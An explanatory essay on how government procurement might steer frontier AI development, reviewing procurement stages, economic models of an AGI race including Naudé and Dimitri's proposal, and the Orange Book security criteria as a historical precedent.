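# Public procurement as a way to steer the design of frontier AI

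## How governments can shape a technology by buying it

Public procurement is the purchase of goods, services or research by a public body under a contract, usually after a competition that follows legal rules. Purchases range from office furniture to aircraft carriers. According to the OECD's *Size of public procurement*, procurement made up 12.7% of GDP in 2023 and about 30% of all government spending in the organisation's member countries, which are mostly wealthy democracies.

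Governments have long used procurement to pursue other policy goals. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) describes how they have used it to favour minority-owned businesses, open surveillance tools to public oversight and reward sustainable production. A supplier that wants the sale has to meet the buyer's conditions. If the buyer is large enough, the supplier may find it cheaper to change the product for every customer than to keep two versions.

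Some economists have proposed using the same mechanism on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work, though authors draw the line differently. They worry about a race in which teams skimp on safety to finish first, and part of their remedy is for a government, or a coalition of governments, to act as buyer. The proposal depends on three claims:

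- A buyer can put ethical limits into the design of an AI system.
- A buyer can cut the number of teams competing to build one.
- A buyer can make the work more transparent.

Governments today can buy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and products that run on them. Private companies make nearly all of these. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, cites a Stanford count in which industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024.

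Whether a government matters to AI companies depends partly on how much it spends, which is hard to measure. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* puts public investment in AI across the European Union at €69 billion in 2023, against €188 billion from private sources. That is over a quarter of the total, but the estimate includes a share of teachers' pay, staff training and computer hardware, so only some of it reaches AI suppliers. In the United States, GAO reports that Congress recently appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI across the federal government. Companies worldwide invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, counted $7.2 billion committed through federal contracts that mention AI between September 2023 and March 2026. Those contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, and the Defense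 Department accounted for 98.9% of it, so the US government's influence as an AI customer lies mainly with the military.

### What a buyer can influence at each stage

A public purchase has seven stages: need, specification, competition, award, acceptance test, performance, and renewal or termination. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) groups the same work into three phases (before, during and after the award), and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) counts six in a typical military purchase.

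The buyer first decides whether it wants AI at all, and for what job, though officials sometimes never make that decision. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, bought software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot. GSA officials told GAO they had set no requirement for one. Many agencies get AI as an upgrade to office software they already license, usually under the existing licence terms, according to *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026), by the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman.

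The next step is the specification, the part of a tender or contract that sets out what the product must be or do. Any limit on design has to be written into it. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* describes standard tender templates for AI projects from Chile's central purchasing body, which include requirements for transparency, privacy, non-discrimination and explainability. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office, calls for clear and specific requirements. It is hard to define a word like "transparency" precisely enough to show that a supplier has failed to meet the requirement. Vague requirements can be hard to enforce, whether they concern ethics or delivery schedules. The Pentagon first funded Maven, an AI programme now at a US intelligence agency, without well-defined requirements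 because it wanted the capability quickly. Officials later told GAO that they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables.

In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, recommends criteria for ranking competing bids. Legal compliance should be mandatory, while explainability, robustness and auditability should earn points, giving an advantage to suppliers who have invested in them. Scoring these qualities instead of requiring them lets a buyer reward openness without excluding every bidder who falls short.

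The buyer can also influence the number of teams through the competition, and American policy favours having more of them. A competitive AI market is one of the three themes of OMB's guidance, and GAO notes that federal rules favour several suppliers over one for certain standing contracts. Losing a bid doesn't close a laboratory, because it keeps its other customers.

When a contract is awarded, the government and the supplier settle who owns the data, who may use the results, and what the supplier must disclose. Leaving out a term can cause problems later. Officials told GAO that FEMA, the US disaster agency, could not give its federal and state partners the outputs of a damage-assessment tool because it had not obtained the rights to share them when it signed the contract. The terms may also not bind the company that built the model, because agencies often buy through a reseller or a software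 integrator. What they can learn or change then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate, a problem that OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) acknowledges. One remedy is a flow-down clause, which requires the main supplier to impose the same duty on its subcontractors, though a developer can still refuse to sell on those terms.

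An acceptance test is the check a buyer makes before it takes delivery and pays. A specification has little force without one, and tests for AI are immature. Officials at the US standards institute, NIST, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist. A buyer can still test for its own purposes, and OMB advises using data that the supplier cannot see. But if the specification requires a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, even a thousand refusals in a thousand trials are weaker evidence of how the model will respond to requests that nobody thought to test.

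After delivery, the buyer oversees performance. Most of the federal AI contracts that GAO examined in depth were for a continuing service, not a product, so the system in use a year later may differ from the one that passed the test. In the Lieber Institute essay, Allenhöfer proposes writing repeated reviews into the contract and requiring the supplier to make the changes that reviewers ask for. Writing such terms takes foresight and time. Another FEMA programme, short of time, ordered from an existing contract and found that it could not require the supplier to test anything after the award.

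The last stage is renewal or termination. Renewal is a convenient time to add conditions because the supplier wants the extension. OMB, for example, told agencies to put its new requirements into existing language-model contracts, where practicable, before extending them. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, counts the power to end a contract unilaterally among the federal government's special powers as a customer. Termination is a blunter tool than renewal, since the agency also loses the system and has to find another.

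### Four kinds of purchase

How much of this a buyer can use depends on what it is buying.

An agency that buys access to a finished model is in the weakest position. US rules treat the deal as an ordinary commercial purchase, on terms customary in the market. Those terms start from the supplier's acceptable use policy, which lists appropriate and inappropriate uses. According to Washington Technology, the agency can ask for broader rights, but the supplier has to agree and will often want more money. Agencies that order through GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts have even less room to negotiate, because they inherit the terms GSA accepted.

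A customised model gives the buyer a say in part of the design. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, looked at what was already available and then commissioned a system to spot signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers. Officials can negotiate terms on usage, data and transparency for work like this, but they often avoid doing so because it is slow. Senior officials at the same department told GAO that a contract under the standard rules can take two years to award. Customising a frontier model usually means adding training, instructions and filters to a base model that the buyer had no part in shaping.

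Research and development is different because the product does not yet exist, so the buyer can help choose its design. American agencies can do this through an "other transaction agreement", a type of contract that falls outside the main federal purchasing rules and lets the parties negotiate most terms themselves. The Pentagon signed four such agreements in 2025, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Washington Technology notes that an agency can use this freedom to secure broad rights, but a supplier can also use it to add restrictions. GAO has also found that these agreements carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts, which is a problem for anyone who hopes public funding will make the work more open.

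Those four deals are easy to overrate. The Pentagon wanted to speed up its own adoption of advanced AI, which is different from commissioning the design of a new model. The deals are worth at most $800 million in total, or about 0.3% of what companies worldwide invested in AI in 2024.

The remaining option is a prize or an advance commitment to buy. The government names a result and promises to pay, or to purchase a set quantity, once somebody achieves it. Its influence over design depends on how it defines that result. The offer gives entrants a reason to design for a safety property from the start only if the definition includes that property and someone can test for it. A drawback is that the money attracts entrants, so a prize could easily increase the number of teams unless its rules restrict who may compete.

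### Why buying after training is late

Developers settle much of a model's behaviour before they quote any government a price. They choose the training data and what the training rewards, and *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* points out that the customer inherits the trade-offs in those choices. Reversing the choices later is difficult and expensive. A customer who wants a different choice may need a new training run, and must either pay for it or persuade the developer that other customers want the same thing. Providing a document or accepting a rule about how the model is used costs the supplier far less.

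In its December 2025 memo, for example, OMB sets a design goal that the language models agencies buy should be truthful and politically neutral. Yet the minimum that agencies must request is the acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, user guides and a channel for complaints. Agencies may ask further questions about training and filters, but OMB advises them, where practicable, not to demand sensitive technical data such as the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on. For now, a buyer mostly gets a description of the design and can decline to buy.

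A government that buys too late to influence one model may still be able to influence the next. Allenhöfer argues in the Lieber Institute essay that companies will invest in responsible design if states reward it consistently, and that similar criteria from several large buyers could change a manufacturer's whole product range. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* similarly argues that the Pentagon's contract conditions can become de facto rules beyond military systems. Both arguments are based on incentives, not measured effects. They also seem stronger for an arms maker, which sells mostly to governments, than for an AI developer with a large private market.

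### Internal and external limits

An internal limit is one that a developer builds into the model's training or software, such as a filter that blocks any answer explaining how to make a nerve agent. An external limit is a rule on who may use the model, where and for what, such as a contract clause that forbids mass surveillance of citizens. With only the clause in place, the model would still do the surveillance, though asking it to would breach the contract.

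An internal limit, built into the software, can stop an act as it happens. Tillipman argues that the remedy for breaking an external limit, such as a contract clause, arrives months or years later and in federal contracting is usually money. But anyone can read an external limit, whereas a buyer has to take an internal one partly on trust. A supplier that runs the software on its own machines may also be able to change the internal limit without asking the buyer.

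Either the buyer or the supplier may want limits. In the economists' proposal, a public buyer pushes a supplier to accept them. But in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, Anthropic insisted on limits that the Pentagon refused.

### Contracts compared with regulation

Unlike a regulation, which applies to everyone within its scope whether they agree or not, a contract binds only its parties, and a supplier who dislikes the terms can decline to sign. A supplier who declines loses one customer, but the government may lose more if no other company has a product as good. "They need the AI companies," Tillipman told Axios about the government's position.

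An agency can write a contract without waiting for a legislature or a treaty, and can include operational details that a general law cannot cover. Partly for these reasons, Allenhöfer recommends procurement as an interim measure until binding rules exist and as a complement to them afterwards. But Allenhöfer concedes in the Lieber Institute essay that only regulation can set durable, uniform standards.

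Contracts look weakest on durability. If one company insists on its restrictions, the government can buy an unrestricted model from another. An article in Lawfare concludes that only legislation creates limits that survive a change of supplier or president. A limit that the government itself demands is similarly vulnerable, because the next administration can drop it. The requirements that OMB set for language models in December 2025 expire after two years unless its director decides otherwise.

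## The original proposal and its model of an AGI race

The economists Wim Naudé, then at Maastricht University, and Nicola Dimitri, of the University of Siena, proposed steering AGI through public purchasing in a 2018 working paper, which a journal published in 2020. Much of their case rests on a mathematical model of a race to build AGI, which they designed to fill a gap in an older model from Oxford University.

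### Skimping on safety to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how much safety competing teams would give up to win. In their model, a fixed number of teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability it can't change and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

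The results also depend on two other quantities. The first is μ (mu), the upper limit on capability. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. If μ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally skilled, and they take no precautions. The second quantity is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

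Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, n teams know nobody's capability, including their own. This can happen because a laboratory may know its staff and budget well and still have little idea how hard the problem is. Suppose every team has safety level s, and one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and a win is worth s × e more to it than a loss. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the chance of disaster in those wins rises by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. Adding teams lowers s because each team has a smaller chance of winning without cutting safety, and so less to lose by cutting it.

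The paper has formulas for two more cases, one in which teams know their own capability and one in which they know everybody's. With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, the chances of disaster are:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Increasing the number of teams from two to five makes the results worse in every row. More information also makes them worse, which surprised the authors. When everyone's capability is public, the front-runner can see who is second and can be only as safe as its lead allows, and that lead is usually smaller when there are more teams.

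As an exception to the rule about numbers, more teams can be safer if each knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still think that the most helpful way to change the number of teams is to merge them, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

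They treat the number of teams as an input and don't explain how a government would get teams to merge or what makes a team enter the race. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) asked how a government can influence the number of competing teams.

### Who enters the race

Their answer begins with an all-pay contest, in which every entrant bears its own costs and only the winner gets the main prize. The prize for building AGI is worth 1. Team i spends an amount xᵢ on research, its rival spends xⱼ, and team i wins with probability

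pᵢ = aᵢxᵢ / (bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ)

The number aᵢ is the team's highest possible chance of success with its technology and knowledge, however much it spends. The number bᵢ measures how hard the research is. If bᵢ is zero and there is no rival, a tiny investment is enough to reach aᵢ. If bᵢ is large, even an unopposed team has to spend heavily. The race can end without a winner.

Naudé and Dimitri assume that each team wants the highest possible chance of winning, as long as it doesn't expect to lose money. With a cost of cᵢ per unit of research, a team breaks even when pᵢ = cᵢxᵢ. Dividing both sides by xᵢ and rearranging gives

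xᵢ + xⱼ = aᵢ/cᵢ − bᵢ

The right-hand side, which they call the team's competition coefficient, is the largest total investment by both teams at which team i can still cover its costs. Better technology raises it, and more expensive or difficult research lowers it.

Proposition 1 follows almost immediately. The team with the higher coefficient invests until it just breaks even. Total investment is then above the level at which its rival would break even, so the rival invests nothing. If a₁/c₁ − b₁ is positive and larger than a₂/c₂ − b₂, the only equilibrium is x₁ = a₁/c₁ − b₁ and x₂ = 0. If neither coefficient is positive, neither team invests. If the two are equal, the teams can split the same total investment in any proportion. The result extends to any number of teams, and only those with the highest coefficient invest.

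In Proposition 2, the leader maximizes profit instead of its chance of winning, so it stops spending earlier. Unopposed, it would invest √(a₁b₁/c₁) − b₁. If that is less than the rival's coefficient, the rival can enter and cover its costs. The rival then invests c₁(a₂/c₂ − b₂ + b₁)²/a₁ − b₁, and the leader invests the rival's coefficient minus that amount.

The extended model includes a second prize for a useful result short of AGI and a tax on the winner. A second prize worth α changes aᵢ in the coefficient to aᵢ + αdᵢ, where dᵢ is the team's maximum chance of getting that prize on its own. A tax at rate t changes aᵢ to (1 − t)aᵢ. The rest of the contest is unchanged.

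### A worked example

In an example with numbers made up to keep the arithmetic simple, a leader has a = 0.4, b = 2 and c = 0.05, and its rival differs only in having a = 0.35. The leader's coefficient is 0.4/0.05 − 2 = 6 and the rival's is 5. The leader therefore invests 6, which gives it a 0.4 × 6/8 = 0.30 probability of winning and costs 6 × 0.05 = 0.30, the same as its expected winnings. The rival would lose money whenever total investment exceeded 5, so it invests nothing.

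Adding a second prize worth 0.5, with d at 0.5 for the leader and 0.45 for the rival, raises the coefficients to 11 and 9.5. There is still only one team, but it invests nearly twice as much, and its chance of building AGI rises to 0.4 × 11/13, or about 0.34. The leader also has a 42% chance of getting only the second prize. Naudé and Dimitri's formula for the chance of building AGI, a + αd − bc, would give 0.55, but that is the expected value of both prizes combined.

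Replacing the second prize with a 50% tax has the opposite effect. The leader's coefficient falls to 2, the leader invests 2, and its chance of building AGI drops to 0.20. At a 75% rate, the leader would give up.

| Case | Leader invests | Rival invests | Chance that somebody builds AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Second prize worth 0.5 | 11 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 50% tax on AGI | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
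| Leader maximises profit | 0.875 | 4.125 | 0.26 |
| Both maximise profit | 1.83 | 1.35 | 0.23 |

The last two rows have no second prize and no tax. A leader that cares about profit lets the rival in and becomes the smaller investor. Yet AGI is less likely than in the first row, because two cautious teams spend less in total than one determined team. So in this model, having more teams does not necessarily bring AGI sooner. Naudé and Dimitri do not analyse the case in the last row, but it uses the same equations.

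### What purchasing is supposed to do

Naudé and Dimitri present public procurement as the practical way to pay the second prize. A government would buy advanced systems that fall short of AGI and use the purchase to shape later development.

The two economists would first use procurement to put limits into the system. They take these limits from the philosopher David Chalmers, whose internal constraints include ethical values, reduced autonomy and a ban on the system having goals of its own. His external constraints go beyond a contract's rules on use and cover the wider relationship between people and machines. They include favouring systems that help workers over systems that replace them, and first building an AGI in a virtual world with no contact with the real one, though Chalmers thought that sealing a system off like this might be impossible. The economists also repeat his suggestions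 for creating internal constraints, which are that a system modelled on the human brain might have more human values, and that the starting conditions and rewards would matter for a system that learns. None of these ideas is close to a requirement that a contracting officer could put in a tender.

Under the proposal, governments would also pay for complementary inventions, technologies that would help people keep up with AGI. Examples include tools that enhance human intelligence, genetic engineering, brain implants and research on uploading minds to computers.

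Coordination is the benefit Naudé and Dimitri argue for most strongly. They point to two European instruments, pre-commercial procurement and the innovation partnership, under which a public buyer pays for research into something that doesn't exist yet. The partnership encourages the buyer and the chosen firms to work together, which they hope would avoid excess competition. Their short column *‘Artificial general intelligence’, economic development and public policy* adds other benefits, including transparency, wider public knowledge of AI, and help with the high sunk costs of research into a friendly AGI.

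In the last and most ambitious part of the proposal, they argue that AGI is a "single best effort" public good, meaning that one country or coalition has to make the effort and everyone benefits from the result. They conclude that a coalition of governments such as the EU should lead the work instead of leaving it to technology companies, and they acknowledge that this would amount to nationalising AGI.

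Alongside public procurement, the original proposal includes a tax on unfriendly AGI. The government would score the finished system's friendliness, f, from 0 to 1, and tax the winner of the race at a rate of 1 − f. The winner would pay nothing if its system were perfectly friendly and lose everything if it were the worst possible one. The proposal's preferred policy combines a high tax with public procurement of a friendly AGI. It also suggests changing patent law, since the first AGI might generate patentable inventions and give its owner a lasting advantage.

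### Where the model and the proposal part ways

In Naudé and Dimitri's model, a team chooses only how much to spend, so safety plays no part in the contest. In the Oxford model, a team chooses how careful to be, and that choice affects both its chance of winning and the chance of disaster. Naudé and Dimitri's tax formula does include friendliness, but as a score that the government assigns at the end and that teams can't spend money to improve. Their model therefore doesn't support the claim that a buyer can put ethical limits into an AI system, though the claim may still be true. It also doesn't support the working paper's statement that a second prize raises the quality of research, because the prize increases investment but nothing in the equations connects investment with quality.

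The tax does have one promising effect that Naudé and Dimitri don't discuss. Suppose the leader's system would score 0.5 for friendliness and the rival's would score 1. After tax, the leader's coefficient falls from 6 to 2 while the rival's stays at 5, so the leader drops out and the rival races alone. In this example, a gap of just over 12.5 percentage points between the two tax rates is enough to make the rival race instead of the leader. A second prize could do something similar if the buyer paid for a result that the safer team was more likely to achieve. A government that could measure friendliness could therefore help to choose which team races, without affecting how either team designed its system. But friendliness is hard to measure, and Naudé and Dimitri offer no method. The tax also comes very late. No one could collect it after an unfriendly AGI had wiped out humanity, so it can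 only work as a threat that investors believe years in advance.

Government purchasing doesn't reduce the number of teams in the model because, under Proposition 1, only one team remains in the race before the government does anything. Naudé and Dimitri argue that a second prize will reduce the number of teams, increase investment, or both, but in their model it normally only increases investment. A large enough prize can also start a race that wouldn't otherwise have happened, by raising a negative coefficient above zero. They also warn that strong patents would attract more teams by raising the returns, but in the model only the front-runner remains even when returns are higher for everybody.

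The result also depends heavily on the teams' goals. Only one team remains because the leader is willing to spend everything it expects to win, a goal few companies' shareholders would choose. If both teams maximise profit instead, both enter, as the last row of the table shows. Naudé and Dimitri thought the evidence was consistent with their prediction of a small field. They estimated that there were about half a dozen serious contenders and noted that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning. But under Proposition 1, half a dozen teams would race only if their coefficients were exactly equal. The race in 2026 also has several competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all signed a White House accord on superintelligence in September.

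A more awkward problem is that the second prize makes AGI more likely. Naudé and Dimitri admit this, and conclude that public control becomes more urgent. But they also list a lower payoff from AGI among the benefits of their policies. The tax lowers that payoff, while the second prize raises it, so the two policies would work against each other if a government adopted both. In the example, the second prize has the same effect on investment as a 62.5% subsidy on AGI itself.

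There are several possible responses to this problem. The model assumes that the same research leads to both prizes. A buyer could instead pay for something that needs different research, such as better tests for dangerous behaviour, and draw money and staff away from the race. It could also make payment conditional on staying out of the race, though a company would presumably want a lot of money to do so. Or a defender of the proposal could accept that AGI would come sooner, provided a public coalition controlled it. That position is coherent, but the argument would then rest on public leadership, and the second prize would add little.

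### A later model in which ethics costs money

A later paper, *Public Procurement and Innovation for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2021), argues that companies sign up to AI ethics principles but have no strong reason to follow them, and that public buyers should give them one. The argument covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and Naudé and Dimitri describe it as complementary to their work on the AGI race.

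In this model, a single company decides whether to develop an AI product, and may decline because the research is too risky for the expected return. A public buyer then offers to fund the project. The company is more likely to get the funding if its product reaches a higher ethical level, but reaching that level costs money. The buyer pays one sum if the project succeeds and a smaller one if it fails, and the company keeps the intellectual property.

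The company's incentive to invest comes from the difference between what the buyer pays for success and what it pays for failure. Suppose that the first €1 million of research would raise the chance of success by five percentage points, and that success would earn the company €15 million. That first million returns €750,000 on average, so the company stays out. If the buyer pays €10 million more for success than for failure, the same million returns €1.25 million and the project becomes worthwhile. The buyer can attach its ethical conditions to that offer.

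This explains how purchasing might work more clearly than anything in the AGI paper. Its weakness is that, in the equations, money spent on ethics raises the chance of technical success exactly as much as money spent on research. Taken literally, this means the company should spend its whole budget on ethics, since that does the research no harm and improves the odds of funding. The Oxford model assumes the opposite, that safety always slows a team down. Real cases probably lie in between, and a buyer needs to know about those, because a supplier hardly needs a public incentive to accept a condition that has no drawback for it.

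The 2021 model also assumes that the buyer can tell how ethical a product is. The paper addresses this in its text instead, saying that the buyer should encourage firms to cooperate, insist on ethical design methods at every stage, open the product to outside scrutiny, give suppliers access to good data so that large firms don't have all of it, and keep records for later audits. The buyer must then verify the result, and the paper suggests doing so through independent audits, rewards for people who find bias or safety flaws, shared reports of accidents, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It also calls for monitoring to continue after delivery.

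Their European examples are modest: software for intensive care units, robots that disinfect hospitals and an app to prevent traffic jams. The two hospital projects attracted venture capital, and the company behind the traffic app raised funds and expanded. These results are evidence that public buyers can help create AI products, but the paper reports no measured effect on the ethics of any of them. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024), in *Directing Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Diffusion*, also argue for procurement as an incentive, again using a simple theoretical model.

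### Are fewer teams safer?

The original proposal uses the Oxford model's idea that an AGI race is safer with fewer teams. Results from newer models mostly support this, but they suggest that the number of teams matters less than what the teams are competing for.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each laboratory gains from reaching the prize sooner but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. If the industry's total danger at a given level of research doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, adding more makes each one race harder. If every extra laboratory brings its own danger, each may do less research as the field grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Gan also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who found that splitting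 a fixed pool of resources among more teams shifts those resources towards speed.

Gan then compares the race with a rule that sets one level of research for everybody. In the main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from another group's scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the figures themselves. If removing the contest for the prize is the first change, it alone closes over 90% of the gap in risk, or 69% if the starting risk is 25%. It closes a smaller share if laboratories first have to bear the full danger they create.

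Two of Gan's other results matter to a public buyer. First, a safety requirement reduces the risk much less than a limit on speed does. Making every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. Second, restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than the same restraint by all, because its rivals slow down only partly. A contract with one supplier restrains only one laboratory. To come close to the effect of restraining them all, a government would have to buy from all the leading developers on the same terms, and those terms would have to cover how fast they work.

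Having few competitors does not guarantee restraint either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models just two firms, which can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, the leader holds back until safety catches up. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Going from five teams to two would therefore do little to prevent a race if those two thought the danger was low. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models only two players and lists this as a limitation, since private companies and smaller states may also be racing.

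Rewards along the way can be designed better than Naudé and Dimitri's second prize if they depend on how a team behaves. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a long race in which any number of teams sell intermediate AI products in every round, and faster teams get a larger share of the market. Teams that ignore safety move faster, but if they are caught they earn nothing in that round. A public buyer could help impose that penalty by refusing products from careless developers. It would need to detect the carelessness and account for enough of those developers' income that losing it would matter to them.

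Another approach is to compensate the losers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the Oxford model to a promise by companies to share extremely large profits. If the losers received part of the winnings, they would mind losing less. In the model, this means lower enmity and safer choices. Like the tax on unfriendly AGI, such a clause reduces what the winner keeps, but nobody has to score the system's friendliness first.

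Cooperation between laboratories can speed up their progress and so add to the risk of catastrophe. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), an intermediary arranges deals for laboratories to share computing power and data, and charges them a fee. The fee is Pigouvian, meaning that it is set to match the harm an activity does to others, which here is the added risk. Naudé and Dimitri treat coordination as a remedy for the race and don't consider this risk. A public buyer that pooled the best teams' staff and computers might end the race and still reach AGI sooner.

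### Openness about what?

Of the benefits the proposal claims, it is least clear about transparency. In their column, Naudé and Dimitri want purchasing to promote it. In the 2018 paper, they expect purchasing to make AI research more open, but also quote the Oxford finding that danger increases as teams learn more about each other. They use this finding as a reason for a government-led coalition, but don't say how much openness the coalition's contracts should require.

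The Oxford finding is narrower than the quotation suggests, because it concerns only knowledge of who is ahead and has exceptions. For example, with two teams and both enmity and μ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's. The chance is lower still, at 50%, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but no contract can stop a laboratory from knowing its own capability.

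Another important assumption is that the Oxford teams choose their level of safety once and can't react to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can react, secrecy makes restraint harder to keep up. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to cheat.

Gan also considers an ideal case in which every laboratory publishes its findings on capability immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each bears all the danger that its own research adds, so they slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because they come late, companies keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read them too.

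A buyer that wants to slow the race would therefore have to ask suppliers to publish their findings or disclose what their unreleased models can do. The openness described in the 2021 paper is mainly outside scrutiny of the product being bought, which could expose faults but would reveal little about how far ahead the supplier was.

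## The US Defense Department's computer security criteria, 1983 to 1999

In August 1983 the US Defense Department published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, a scale for rating how well a computer system protects secrets. It was known as the Orange Book, after the colour of its cover. The government wanted to buy highly rated products, and officials hoped that companies would redesign their operating systems to earn high ratings. This is the closest precedent in computing for what Naudé and Dimitri propose, although the department could say fairly precisely what it wanted, which a buyer of "friendly" AI could not do.

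MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, call the US military the world's most important buyer of computer systems from the 1940s onward. Even so, Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, concludes that the government was too small a market to fundamentally change how companies built their products. Lipner had studied the Air Force's security problem in the early 1970s, reviewed the Orange Book before publication, and managed a high-security project at the manufacturer Digital Equipment.

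### From commissioning systems to rating them

During the 1960s, computers began to serve many users at once. The military wanted people with different security clearances to share a machine without anyone seeing secrets they weren't entitled to, and no product could guarantee that. In 1972 an Air Force panel estimated that lacking such systems cost $100 million a year. The panel expected the government to pay for research and then write the results into procurement specifications, which suppliers would meet. Lipner finds it surprising that the panel's report does not discuss the commercial computer industry, which made products for a broad market and treated the government as one customer among many.

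The Defense Department paid for several secure systems, mostly from research contractors that didn't sell computers commercially. One of the largest efforts, a secure version of the Multics operating system, lost its funding in 1976. By the end of the 1970s Stephen Walker, a department official, had changed the strategy so that companies would design products for general sale, and the government would publish criteria and judge the results. In 1981 the department opened a computer security centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, to evaluate the products.

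### What separated C2 from A1

The Orange Book had seven classes, and each included the requirements of the classes below it.

| Class | Main addition | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing (the default for an unrated product) | – |
| C1 | Users can control access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, audit records, no access to another user's leftover data | 32 |
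| B1 | Security labels, and access rules that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the system's specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A computer-assisted proof that the specification fits the model | 4 |

The counts come from Lipner and include repeat evaluations of updated products.

A company could reach C2 without changing a system's basic architecture. The examples in a 1982 draft were add-on packages for an existing IBM operating system. C2's weakness is that users decide who may see their files, and any program they run can change that access too. If an analyst with access to secret files runs a game that contains hidden code, the game has the analyst's permissions and can copy a secret file into a public one.

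Systems rated B1 or higher had to prevent this. Every file and running program carried a label, such as "secret" or "unclassified". A program couldn't read a file with a higher label than its own or write to a file with a lower one. The game could still read the secret file, but it couldn't copy the contents anywhere public, even with the analyst's permission.

An A1 system enforced the same rule, but its developers had to build it differently. All access to data went through a mechanism called a reference monitor, which programs could not bypass or alter and which had to be small enough for people to analyse completely. Designers usually put it in a security kernel, a core beneath the rest of the operating system, so that a mistake elsewhere couldn't break the rule. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) describes LOCK, a system that Honeywell began in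 1987 under a government contract to meet or exceed A1. In LOCK, a separate computer attached to the main one made the access decisions. Fewer than 1,000 lines of code ran in the processor's most privileged mode, although the security-critical code totalled nearly 116,000 lines.

The developer of an A1 system wrote the security rule as a mathematical model, wrote a formal specification of the design, and used approved theorem-proving software to show that the design obeyed the rule. The developer also had to give evidence, but not proof, that the program code matched the design. Officials had planned a higher class that would require this proof, but dropped the idea because, on one early project, trained specialists could verify only about two to six lines of code a day. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that the computer scientists Robert Boyer and J Moore called the official approach a "travesty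 of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, of the research institute SRI, thought it sensible, because proofs about code are irrelevant if the design is wrong.

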